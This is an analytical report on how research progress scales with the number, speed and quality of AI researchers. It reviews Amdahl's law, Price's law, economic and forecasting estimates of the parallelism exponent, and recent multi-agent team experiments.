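Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the limit. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, then:

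speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

When a tenth of a job is sequential, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 workers 9.2 times and 1,000 workers 9.9 times. No number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast. The elasticity of speed with respect to the number of workers falls to 0.5 at nine workers and 0.08 at 100.

The law applies fully to identical copies, since a thousand copies waiting for a training run wait as long as one. But how much of a job is sequential depends partly on how it is divided. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. At first the compiler failed hundreds of tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, a single huge program. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each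 other's fixes, so using 16 agents was no better than using one.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler and the rest with the new one. Each agent then ran into different bugs and could work on its own again. This required a compiler that was already known to work. Researchers looking for a better way to train models have no such reference, so they may find it harder to split one large problem into many small ones.

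A bigger staff can also take on more projects instead of finishing the same project sooner. Liang gives this argument, known as Gustafson's law, as the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's law. It applies well to jobs with many independent parts, such as looking for security flaws in software. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 programs for such flaws, the agents kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. But the argument applies less to a takeoff, because each generation of AI systems must exist before it can help build the next.

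Some delays in human science wouldn't affect AI researchers. Yudkowsky mentions the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new theory wins only when its opponents die and a generation grows up with it. If that is true, hiring more scientists doesn't make new theories win sooner, but AI systems need not wait for anyone to retire. But a company that keeps people in charge of its AI researchers adds a sequential step. Liang treats the decisions that need human judgement as the sequential part of the job. If those decisions make up 5% of the job, it can't be done more than 20 times faster.

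### The quality of later hires

A company that hires the best candidates first has to accept weaker ones as it grows. Its number of researchers can then double while their total research ability less than doubles, even if nobody duplicates work or loses time to meetings.

Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members, but Kasparov won after four months. Most of the players were too weak to add much, and the strong ones couldn't transfer their skill to the rest, as an AI system could by copying itself. The game is weaker evidence than it appears because Kasparov was reading the team's discussions, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in a later note.

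The hundred-thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first, so adding copies doesn't lower average ability the way hiring weaker researchers does. If weaker hires explain part of the discount seen in human research, a λ estimated from human data is too low for AI researchers in that respect. But copies lack the variety of a human staff, so they are likely to overlook the same things, which is another form of the duplication problem.

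### Which assumptions give a square root

None of the formulas so far is a square root, and another simple model of research is even further from one. In that model, each researcher proposes one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and only the best idea matters. The expected quality of the best idea is 1.5 standard deviations above average with 10 researchers, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The table below compares the models, with the result for ten researchers set to 1 in each column.

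| Researchers | Square-root rule | Random choice among 100 projects | A tenth of the work in sequence | Best idea from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Some assumptions do produce a square root. If the chance that an idea is worth more than v falls as 1/v², which is a much longer tail than a bell curve has, then the value of the best of N ideas grows with the square root of N. The duplication model also produces a square root if there are infinitely many projects and the k-th most popular attracts a share of researchers proportional to 1/k². But both results require an exponent of exactly 2. If the chance falls as 1/v³ instead, the value of the best idea grows only with the cube root of N. No one has shown that the exponent for AI research is 2.

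A constant λ lets a forecaster describe several effects with one number. Over a narrow range this works well, because almost any smooth curve is close to a power law, but it can be far off for large increases. Suppose a company has one researcher per project, and an economist correctly measures its elasticity as 0.58. With a constant exponent, a hundredfold increase in staff would make progress 14.6 times as fast, but if the duplication model is correct and no new projects appear, progress would be only 1.6 times as fast.

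### Why speed is worth more than numbers

A company could also get ten times the research labour by making each researcher ten times as fast. In an online exchange in December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this is the same as having ten times as many researchers. Hanson said that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that a hundred times as many people achieve far less than the original number would in a hundred times as many years, and cited the saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

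A more general version of Yudkowsky's argument is that a researcher who is ten times as fast can do the work of ten colleagues one task after another and finish when they would have. Ten researchers at normal speed can't match the fast one on a sequence of ten steps, because each step has to wait for the one before. The fast researcher also doesn't need to coordinate with colleagues or risk duplicating their work. Ten different people might bring a wider range of ideas, but ten identical copies of one researcher would have much less of this advantage.

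If researchers and experiments all ran s times as fast, the same discoveries would happen in the same order in 1/s of the time, so the pace would be s times as high whatever the value of λ. This suggests separating speed from numbers in the equation for idea production:

pace of progress ∝ s · N^λ

With λ at one half, ten times the speed makes progress ten times as fast, while ten times the researchers make it 3.2 times as fast. The difference is large for the AI workforce that Redwood Research imagined, with 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. This workforce supplies a thousand times the labour of 1,000 human researchers. If speed counts the same as extra researchers, progress is 32 times as fast (√1,000). If speed counts separately, progress is about 224 times as fast (50 × √20).

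The second figure is a maximum, because it assumes that experiments also run 50 times as fast. Yudkowsky (2013) accepts this limit for sciences that depend on scarce instruments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. A laboratory that closes at night must be limited more by researchers' time than by equipment, since otherwise it would keep the equipment running. AI research is closer to astronomy, because companies keep their chips busy around the clock.

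Hanson granted that a model could treat the speed of researchers differently from their number, but objected to models that consider only speed. He noted that research companies such as Intel will accept fewer working hours from someone with more experience. This shows that ability matters as well as speed, but a company could still prefer one fast researcher to ten slow ones of the same ability.

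Yudkowsky also sees the principle in the history of science. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet in his judgement the world didn't change more in the later period. This is weak evidence about λ, because he calls it an impression and because we would see the same pattern if discoveries had become harder to make.

### Price's law

Another square root often comes up in discussions of research productivity. Derek J. de Solla Price proposed in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* that if a field has N authors, √N of them write half its papers. The encyclopedia entry *Price's law* gives an example in which 25 authors write 100 papers, so five of them should account for 50.

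Price's law describes how a field's papers are divided among its authors, with √N of the N authors writing half of them. It doesn't determine λ, which describes how the total changes when there are more researchers. The total would be proportional to √N only if those top authors wrote the same number of papers each, on average, however large the field was, and the law doesn't include that assumption.

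A short calculation shows that Price's law is compatible with very different values of λ. Black (2004) writes in *Lotka's law* that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n^a of the number with one paper, and that a is often close to 2. If a is 2, the k-th most productive author writes a number of papers proportional to 1/k, and the top k authors together write a number roughly proportional to the logarithm of k. The logarithm of √N is half the logarithm of N, so the top √N of N authors write about half the papers, as Price proposed.

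Suppose an employer hires from this field, starting with the most productive author and working down the list. Going from 100 authors to 10,000 only about doubles the number of papers, far less than the tenfold gain under the square-root rule. But if the employer hires authors at random, 100 times as many authors write about 100 times as many papers. Price's law describes the field equally well in both cases.

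The law isn't well supported as a description of authorship either. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* derives the distribution of papers that would satisfy the law exactly and finds no evidence that real publication records follow that distribution. *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out that the law fails when a field grows or merges with another. If two fields of 100 authors each have 10 people who write half the papers, the merged field has 200 authors and 20 such people, but Price's law predicts about 14.

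## How well the square-root figure is supported

No one has measured λ for AI research. Economists have estimated similar exponents from patents, while AI forecasters have mostly chosen values that seemed reasonable, between about 0.3 and 0.7. Some of the disagreement arises because the values measure different things.

### Values from the economics of innovation

Jones introduced λ in 1995 without estimating it. His argument required only that λ be above 0 and no higher than 1, and his data on growth and the number of scientists are evidence about the ratio λ/β rather than λ alone.

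Samuel Kortum came closer to a measurement in a 1993 paper on the United States, where he reported estimates of the elasticity of patents to research spending from about 0.1 to 0.6. The square-root figure corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, near the top of this range. A hundred times the spending would bring about 1.6 times as many patents at the bottom of the range and about 16 times as many at the top.

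The elasticity of patents can be higher or lower than λ. When one company doubles its research and its rivals don't, some of its new patents may cover inventions that a rival would have made anyway, so the company's elasticity is higher than the whole field's. Rising salaries lower the elasticity with respect to spending. Suppose an industry doubles its research spending, but salaries rise, so the money pays for only 60% more researchers. If patents rise by 41%, the elasticity is 0.5 with respect to spending but 0.74 with respect to researchers.

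Two later papers that forecasters often cite for this equation don't estimate λ either. In 1998 Jones and John Williams used productivity studies to calculate the social return to research, conservatively, at about 30% a year. That return combines the losses from duplication with the benefits that later researchers get from earlier discoveries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, sets λ to 1 in its main calculations. It found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, improvements have become 18 times as hard to find, but if λ is 0.5, they have become only 4.2 times as hard (√18) and crowding explains the rest.

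Some evidence counts against a λ close to zero, though not against one half. Economic growth has not accelerated as populations have grown, and many models explain this by assuming that researchers spread across an ever wider range of products. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) points out that these models have a strange implication: under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in living standards. Severely diminishing returns to research would avoid that implication, but the paper calls this assumption empirically questionable.

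### Values in forecasts of AI progress

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model combines labour and compute into a single research input and raises it to an assumed power of 0.7. When a reviewer suggested that this discount was too mild, Davidson replied that it didn't need to cover rising salaries, because he had been thinking about growth in the number of people, and that AI researchers don't get worse as their number grows. He accepted that the discount might still be too small.

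Other forecasters have reused Davidson's exponent of 0.7. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research once estimated that the quality-adjusted labour working on language models was doubling every year. He used the exponent to conclude that this was like having the same staff work 1.6 times as fast each year. Two forecasts with the same λ may therefore rest on a single judgement.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, sets λ to 0.6. It also assumes that labour and compute for experiments each account for half of software progress. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives an exponent of 0.3 on the number of researchers when compute stays the same. The simulations draw this exponent from a range of 0.15 to 0.6.

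In his later estimates, Greenblatt compares adding researchers with speeding them up, and puts the exponent at about 0.5 for changes from an AI company's present size. Some forecasters use a lower value of 0.4. An exponent of 0.4 has the believable implication that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, but it also implies that a single average researcher working 16 times as fast could match all 1,000, which is not believable. With an exponent of 0.2, which has also been discussed, the lone researcher would need to be only four times as fast.

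An exponent of 0.4 can therefore be right for a large company only if the exponent is higher for small groups, where there is less crowding. If the exponent keeps falling as groups grow, a value that is correct for today's companies is too high for a company with a hundred times as many researchers.

A lower figure of 0.32 comes from a survey for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff published in 2025. The survey asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a tenth of their compute. From their answers, Greenblatt calculated an exponent of 0.43 for compute and 0.32 for the number of researchers. It is unclear how well these exponents reflect the answers. An exponent of 0.43 means that a tenth of the compute would slow progress by 63%, but Forethought reports that the researchers expected a 40% slowdown, which would give an exponent of only 0.22. Even if the calculation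 is right, the answers were guesses about a situation the researchers hadn't experienced.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a later, more elaborate model from the team behind AI 2027. The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It applies a λ of about 0.5 only to coding, so having a hundred times as many coders helps about as much as making the existing coders ten times faster. It then combines this labour with experiment compute, which limits how much the extra coding helps. The developers say that only some of their parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

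| Origin | Exponent | Basis | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kortum | 0.1 to 0.6 | Estimates from data | Patents gained from more research spending |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | Assumption | Growth gained from more researchers |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 0.7 | Assumption | Pace gained from more labour and compute together |
| Forethought, λ | 0.6 | Assumption | Value of more researchers compared with faster ones |
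| Forethought, combined exponent | 0.3 (range 0.15 to 0.6) | 0.6 times labour's assumed share | Pace gained from more researchers with the same compute |
| Greenblatt | About 0.5 | Judgement | Value of more researchers compared with faster ones |
| Harsh case | 0.4 | Judgement | Unclear; possibly includes the shortage of compute |
| AI 2027 survey | 0.32 | Calculation from researchers' guesses | Pace gained from more researchers with the same compute |
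| AI Futures Model | About 0.5 | Assumption | Value of more coders compared with faster ones |

### Why the values are not comparable

Suppose that a company doubles its research staff but buys no chips. The researchers get in each other's way, and each of them has half as much compute for experiments. Some of the exponents in the table include only the crowding, and others include both effects. A simple formula separates them:

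pace of progress ∝ (N^λ)^α · C^(1−α)

N is the number of researchers, C is experiment compute, and α is the exponent on labour already discounted for parallel work. The parameter λ compares adding researchers with making them faster, and λα gives the full effect of adding researchers with compute held fixed.

In Forethought's median case, λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so λα is 0.3. If the two exponents in the AI 2027 calculation, 0.43 and 0.32, fit the same formula, then α is 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 and λ is 0.32 / 0.57 = 0.56. On that reading the two sources nearly agree, and the apparent gap between 0.6 and 0.32 is almost entirely due to comparing λ with λα.

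Mixing up the two kinds of exponent can cause large errors. If λα is 0.3, having 100 times as many researchers makes progress 4 times as fast on the same chips. A forecaster who took 0.3 as λ and then made a separate allowance for compute would count the compute shortage twice and get a factor of only 2. A forecaster who used 0.6 for λ but made no allowance for compute would get a factor of 16.

Forecasters often apply the square-root rule to cases where the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and the stock of chips doesn't change. There, an exponent of about 0.3 has slightly better support than 0.5, though that support comes from one survey and one set of assumptions. An exponent of 0.5 is a more natural choice for comparing the number of researchers with their speed, or for a company whose compute grows along with its staff.

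Another difference is whether the discount applies to researchers' speed as well as their number. Forethought's main equation applies λ to the whole research input, including speed. But when the paper estimates the immediate effect of automating research, it applies λ only to the number of researchers. In its example, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. With the same values for λ and α, discounting both number and speed gives 900^0.3, or 7.7 times the pace, while discounting only the number gives 30^0.3 × 30^0.5, or about 15 times.

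### How much the choice matters

The table below applies the plain power law from the start of this report, in which the pace is proportional to R^λ.

| λ | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Pace with 10,000 times the researchers | Increase in researchers needed for 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 16 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 630 times | 27 times |

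The highest result is about 6 times the lowest with a hundred times the researchers, and 40 times the lowest with 10,000 times the researchers. With that many researchers, a λ of 0.7 would let a company do a year's research in 14 hours, less time than many single experiments take.

Trammell objects to a constant λ because of results like this. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work and putting the results back together. Adding researchers helps only until their number reaches the limit set by this technology. His example is a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several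 rounds. A good simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting them test many changes at once.

### Why history cannot isolate λ

AI companies have been hiring researchers, buying chips and using up the easier ideas all at the same time. Suppose that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A depends on labour L and compute C according to a power law:

growth rate of A ∝ L^a · C^c · A^(−β)

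Here a is the full effect of labour, the same quantity as λα. If all three grow at steady rates, the right side has to stay constant, so:

a × (growth of L) + c × (growth of C) = β × (growth of A)

That is one equation with three unknown exponents. The following table uses figures close to those that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with staff growing 2.5-fold a year, chips 3.3-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Each row fits these figures exactly.

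| Labour exponent (a) | Compute exponent (c) | Difficulty exponent (β) | Pace with 100 times the researchers and the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 16 times |

More years of steady growth wouldn't help to choose between the rows, but a sudden change might. If a company lost half its researchers in a month and kept all its chips, the slowdown would be informative. However, the people who leave a company are rarely a random half, and those who stay can keep up progress for a while by finishing existing projects. Comparing companies is also difficult, because those with more researchers usually have more chips, and the companies all learn from each other's results.

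The number of researchers is an uncertain measure of labour. Greenblatt thinks that the number of people working on language models was roughly tripling each year while their average quality fell, so effective labour only doubled each year. In that case, a true exponent of 0.8 on effective labour would appear as 0.5 when estimated from headcount.

Forethought handles this problem by treating the returns to research effort, r, as the quantity that historical data can determine. Its simulations draw r and the labour exponent separately, so a high labour exponent requires a high β to fit the observed r. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves the labour exponent almost as uncertain as before. In these simulations, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial jump, and the labour exponent affects only how sharply.

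Trammell thinks that methods for dividing up research have usually improved fast enough that the number of researchers was a tighter constraint than the limit on parallel work. If he is right, the historical record would also contain no sign of that limit, even if a hundredfold increase in researchers would reach it.

### Experiments with teams of agents

An experimenter can change the number of AI researchers and keep everything else the same, as in Trammell's proposed test of larger and larger groups of agents over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better coordination tools could show whether they raise the number of agents that can usefully work at once. Trammell suggests training NanoGPT, a small language model, as a suitable problem, and has also suggested studying past improvements to that training. Researchers could have found these improvements at the same time if each works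 without the others, but probably had to find them in order if many work only in combination.

When progress is measured over a fixed period, larger groups get further and so face harder problems by the end, which lowers the estimated exponent. In the example at the start of this report, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the original staff doubled efficiency in a year, and a hundred times as many researchers raised it 11-fold. That is one doubling against about 3.5, so comparing doublings would give an exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.5. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same target avoids this problem. According to the equation for idea production, the time a group of constant size R takes to reach any given level of efficiency is proportional to 1/R^λ, whatever β is.

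Several teams have published related experiments since Trammell made his proposal in July 2026, but none appears to have reported a value of λ. The most useful experiment comes from Microsoft Research. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave between 1 and 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. The agents had no manager, so they claimed tasks, shared what they learned and merged their work into a shared codebase. The score was the share of tests that the new program passed.

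On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, 8 agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes and 128 agents at 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents reached the target about three times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.4 (ln 3/ln 16). This estimate is rough because agents may have reached the target well before the checkpoint that recorded it. If the checkpoints were 30 minutes apart, the exponent could be as low as 0.25, if 8 agents took just over 60 minutes and 128 agents took nearly 30, or considerably higher than 0.4, if 128 agents took much less than 30 minutes.

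In the same experiment, a single agent ended with a score of 33.9% on pandoc, 128 agents with 50.9% and 1,024 agents with 55.1%. Treating the score as progress would give an exponent of only about 0.08 between 1 and 128 agents. But the remaining tests are presumably harder than those the agents passed early, so this figure reflects rising difficulty as well as λ. Rebuilding a known program is also easier to divide up than research, since the tests show what is missing and many parts don't depend on each other. That makes 0.4 more likely to be too high than too low for the kind of research Trammell has in mind.

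Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested tasks closer to research in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran up to 100 agents, all using a fairly small model, for 12 hours on each of 12 problems, including three in machine learning. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. The results broadly follow the bell-curve model described earlier, in which the best of many attempts improves very slowly as the number of attempts grows.

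Sharing ideas helped, but only up to a point. On all four problems where Wang and colleagues tried a single large team, the team's score fell as it grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than one team of 100. Putting a manager in charge of each team made the results worse, although Cursor's agents had worked better with planners. The benefit of additional agents therefore depends heavily on how they are organised, and there may be no single λ for a hundred agents.

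One of their results also conflicts with the usual view that making agents faster helps more than adding agents. On a machine-learning task, giving one agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Using the extra six hours to run a second agent in parallel raised the score by 5.4 points. Doubling an agent's time is equivalent to doubling its speed, so here two agents did better than one agent at twice the speed. The likely reason is that this model makes little progress late in a long session, which may not be true of stronger models.

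The published task most similar to Trammell's is nanochat-autoresearch, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents working in parallel with a single agent. The four agents did no better on this task, though they scored 21% higher on a programming-contest problem. Four agents are too few to show how a large group would do, but the result is a reason not to assume that research on language models is easy to divide.

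*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that OpenAI had around ten thousand agents working at once in the group that produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent, so no one knows how much the additional agents helped. The paper also reports that Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, and that scores rose with diminishing returns.

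METR (2026) has proposed measuring how much an AI system can improve heavily optimised code for a given amount of money, including the cost of experiments. This would show how the price of an improvement rises, but it would not measure λ, which concerns the difference between spending the same money on ten agents for a day and on one agent for ten days.

An experiment meant to predict a software intelligence explosion would also need to limit the agents' total compute. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, each agent had its own environment for trying out ideas, so a hundred agents could run a hundred times as many trials as one. Agents at a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to share them.

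## How AI researchers differ from extra human researchers

A company can hire more people, but it can't speed up their thinking or turn an average researcher into an outstanding one. With AI researchers, it can use the same inference compute to run many copies of a model, fewer copies at a higher speed, or fewer copies of a more capable model. The square-root discount applies directly only to the number of copies.

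### Trading copies for speed or quality

Prices give a rough exchange rate between copies and speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that customers can run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price. On a fixed budget, the fast version produces half the total output. Each copy does 2.5 times as much, so the customer can run only a fifth as many. If the pace of progress is proportional to s · N^λ, the earlier formula for speed and numbers, switching to the fast version multiplies the pace by 2.5 × 0.2^λ:

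| λ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace after switching to fewer, faster copies | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The break-even value, 0.57, is in the middle of the range that forecasters use, so they would disagree about which version to buy. The square-root rule slightly favours the fast version. But that version's price may not reflect how much compute it uses, and the formula assumes that experiments speed up along with the researchers. Both figures for λ at or below 0.5 therefore probably favour speed too much.

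Using a larger model also reduces the number of copies a company can run. A model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times the operations for each token, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies. With λ at one half, that reduction cuts the pace of research to 32% of what it was. The larger model is worth running if its higher quality helps at least as much as making each copy 3.2 times as fast. A company can also improve its existing agents by having them reason longer, make more attempts or use tools more. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares spending a fixed budget on one stronger agent with spreading it over many.

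### The slow-corporations thought experiment

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use three imaginary companies to estimate the combined effect of the number, speed and quality of researchers. All three companies have the same total compute, measured in years of running an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
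|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Usual mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100-years per person-year of research | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The time to work represents the researchers' speed. AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. AutomatedCorp's staff numbers are based on a company with 10 million H100s that uses a fifth of them to run researchers, with ten chips for each fast copy.

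Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match what SlowCorp would achieve in at most about a tenth of a year. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp increases speed by the same factor of 50 as going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and increases staff by more. So AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why adding labour would speed up progress so much less than removing it slows progress down.

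The staff numbers account for crowding, which is one reason adding labour might help less. NormalCorp has 5 times SlowCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. With a parallel-work exponent of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, the two increases have about the same effect (5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2). The exponents are assumptions that make the comparison fair, not estimates from data.

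Multiplying the 3.2 from extra staff by the 50 from extra speed gives 160, so a guess of 20 already includes a large allowance for limited experiment compute. In the earlier formula with a separate exponent α for labour, 160^α equals 20 when α is 0.59, close to the 0.57 implied by the AI 2027 survey. Greenblatt produced the figures behind both values, so their agreement is only weak support. If we ignore quality, speed contributes a factor of about 10 and having 50 times the staff contributes a factor of only 2.

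Greenblatt defends the symmetry by imagining aliens who have as much compute as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and have only median researchers. An ordinary human company would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. We have no reason to think our position is special unless we have specific evidence that the returns to labour run out just above human speed.

Losing researchers may slow a company more than gaining them speeds it up, because companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps if the land stays the same. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, which he takes as evidence against the idea that labour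 and compute are in balance only within a narrow range. A commenter on the forum version of *Slow corporations* replied that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that the number of these experiments has not grown in the same way.

Another commenter raised a stronger objection. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and one week is too short for a normal pretraining run. Its staff would struggle partly because today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated much more of its experimentation and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp therefore lacks both labour and suitable methods, whereas AutomatedCorp has abundant labour but gains no corresponding advantage from its methods. If unsuitable methods account for much of SlowCorp's tenfold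 disadvantage, the comparison exaggerates AutomatedCorp's advantage.

A third commenter thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one, because 1,000 research groups might each find the same 20 insights. Greenblatt answered that even with a pessimistic exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, having 50 times as many is worth about as much as making the existing ones 5 times as fast, so most of AutomatedCorp's labour advantage comes from its 50-fold speed. That is a good answer for a company that runs fast copies, but not for one that uses its compute to run more copies at a slower speed. The thought experiment also assumes that someone has already solved the problem of copies thinking alike.

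### Trammell's ceiling

Even with an exponent of 0.3, each additional copy at AutomatedCorp still adds something, however many there are. In Trammell's model, described earlier, additional copies stop helping once a company reaches the limit set by its parallelization technology:

useful research effort = min(R, P)

R is the supply of research effort, and P is the most that the company can use at once with its current tools. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers but could use 20,000 with its current tools. Under the square-root rule, 100,000 researchers would make progress 10 times as fast, and 10 million would make it 100 times as fast. With the ceiling, both would make progress 4.5 times as fast, the same as 20,000 researchers.

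Trammell attributes the ceiling to sequential steps and the need for coordination, two of the causes of diminishing returns described earlier. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time but don't make each one finish sooner. A company also can't avoid these problems by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

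The usual equation overstates the gain from very large numbers of AI copies because it applies an exponent from ordinary research staffs to staffs hundreds or thousands of times larger. The ceiling on that gain may not appear in the historical record.

Formulas for AI agents can contain the same assumption. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for how a research system's performance depends on its number of agents and its running time. The formula closely fits every combination tested, but it was required to approach a perfect score as the number of agents grows, however short the running time. The close fit is therefore no evidence against a ceiling on performance outside the tested range.

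A milder alternative is that the exponent falls gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which credits Trammell with the point, suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would first split up the tasks that are easy to divide, leaving tasks that are harder to divide. Greenblatt's drop from 0.7 to 0.3 has a similar effect.

Experiments suggest that the limit on gains from adding agents depends heavily on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) varied how many subtasks had to wait for others and found that Amdahl's law limited what larger teams could gain. Teams gained most when the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when they formed a long sequence. *Avalon-M1* cites an experiment with more than a thousand agents whose results followed a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off. But in the Microsoft experiment described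 earlier, where the task was to rebuild an existing program, adding agents still helped at 1,024.

A company can raise the ceiling on how much compute a project can use productively by improving its tools. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams. But human researchers may still have to coordinate the agents. According to *Avalon-M1*, when OpenAI had about ten thousand agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, human researchers chose which version of the problem each group tackled, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups. If a company kept that arrangement during a takeoff, its ceiling would depend partly on how fast those people could work.

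The long-run outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the following table illustrates with invented numbers. In the table, the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the company run twice as many copies, λ is 0.6, and β is 0.4.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Ceiling after each doubling of efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency after each doubling |
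|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | 2 times or more | Rises by 15%, as in the usual equation |
| More slowly, but fast enough to outpace rising difficulty | 1.74 times | Rises by 6% |
| Just fast enough to offset rising difficulty | 1.59 times | Stays the same |

Progress accelerates indefinitely in the first two cases. In the last case, automating research can raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. If the ceiling rose even more slowly, growth would slow down. Returns to research effort, r, are 1.5 in every row. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a software intelligence explosion, though forecasters usually treat it as enough.

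Trammell doesn't estimate where the ceiling is or how fast it rises, and says researchers have barely studied the question. His argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on millions of extra copies, but a weaker reason to distrust forecasts that rely on faster or more capable copies. He names growing intelligence as a separate way for AI to accelerate research.

### Sharing information between copies

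Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling in one large jump. A new copy starts with the same weights (the parameters learned in training) as every other copy, and a company can give it the same context. It doesn't need years of education or months to learn how the company works. Copies can read each other's code and experiment logs directly. They also presumably won't leave to start a competitor with what they know.

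Giving copies access to the same information doesn't guarantee that they use it well. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) reports that existing systems of research agents have difficulty preserving knowledge of failed directions over long experiments. Shared information can also make the copies' work more alike. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories published studies on a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. Their citation chains were no deeper than expected by chance, which gave little sign that they were building on one another's discoveries.

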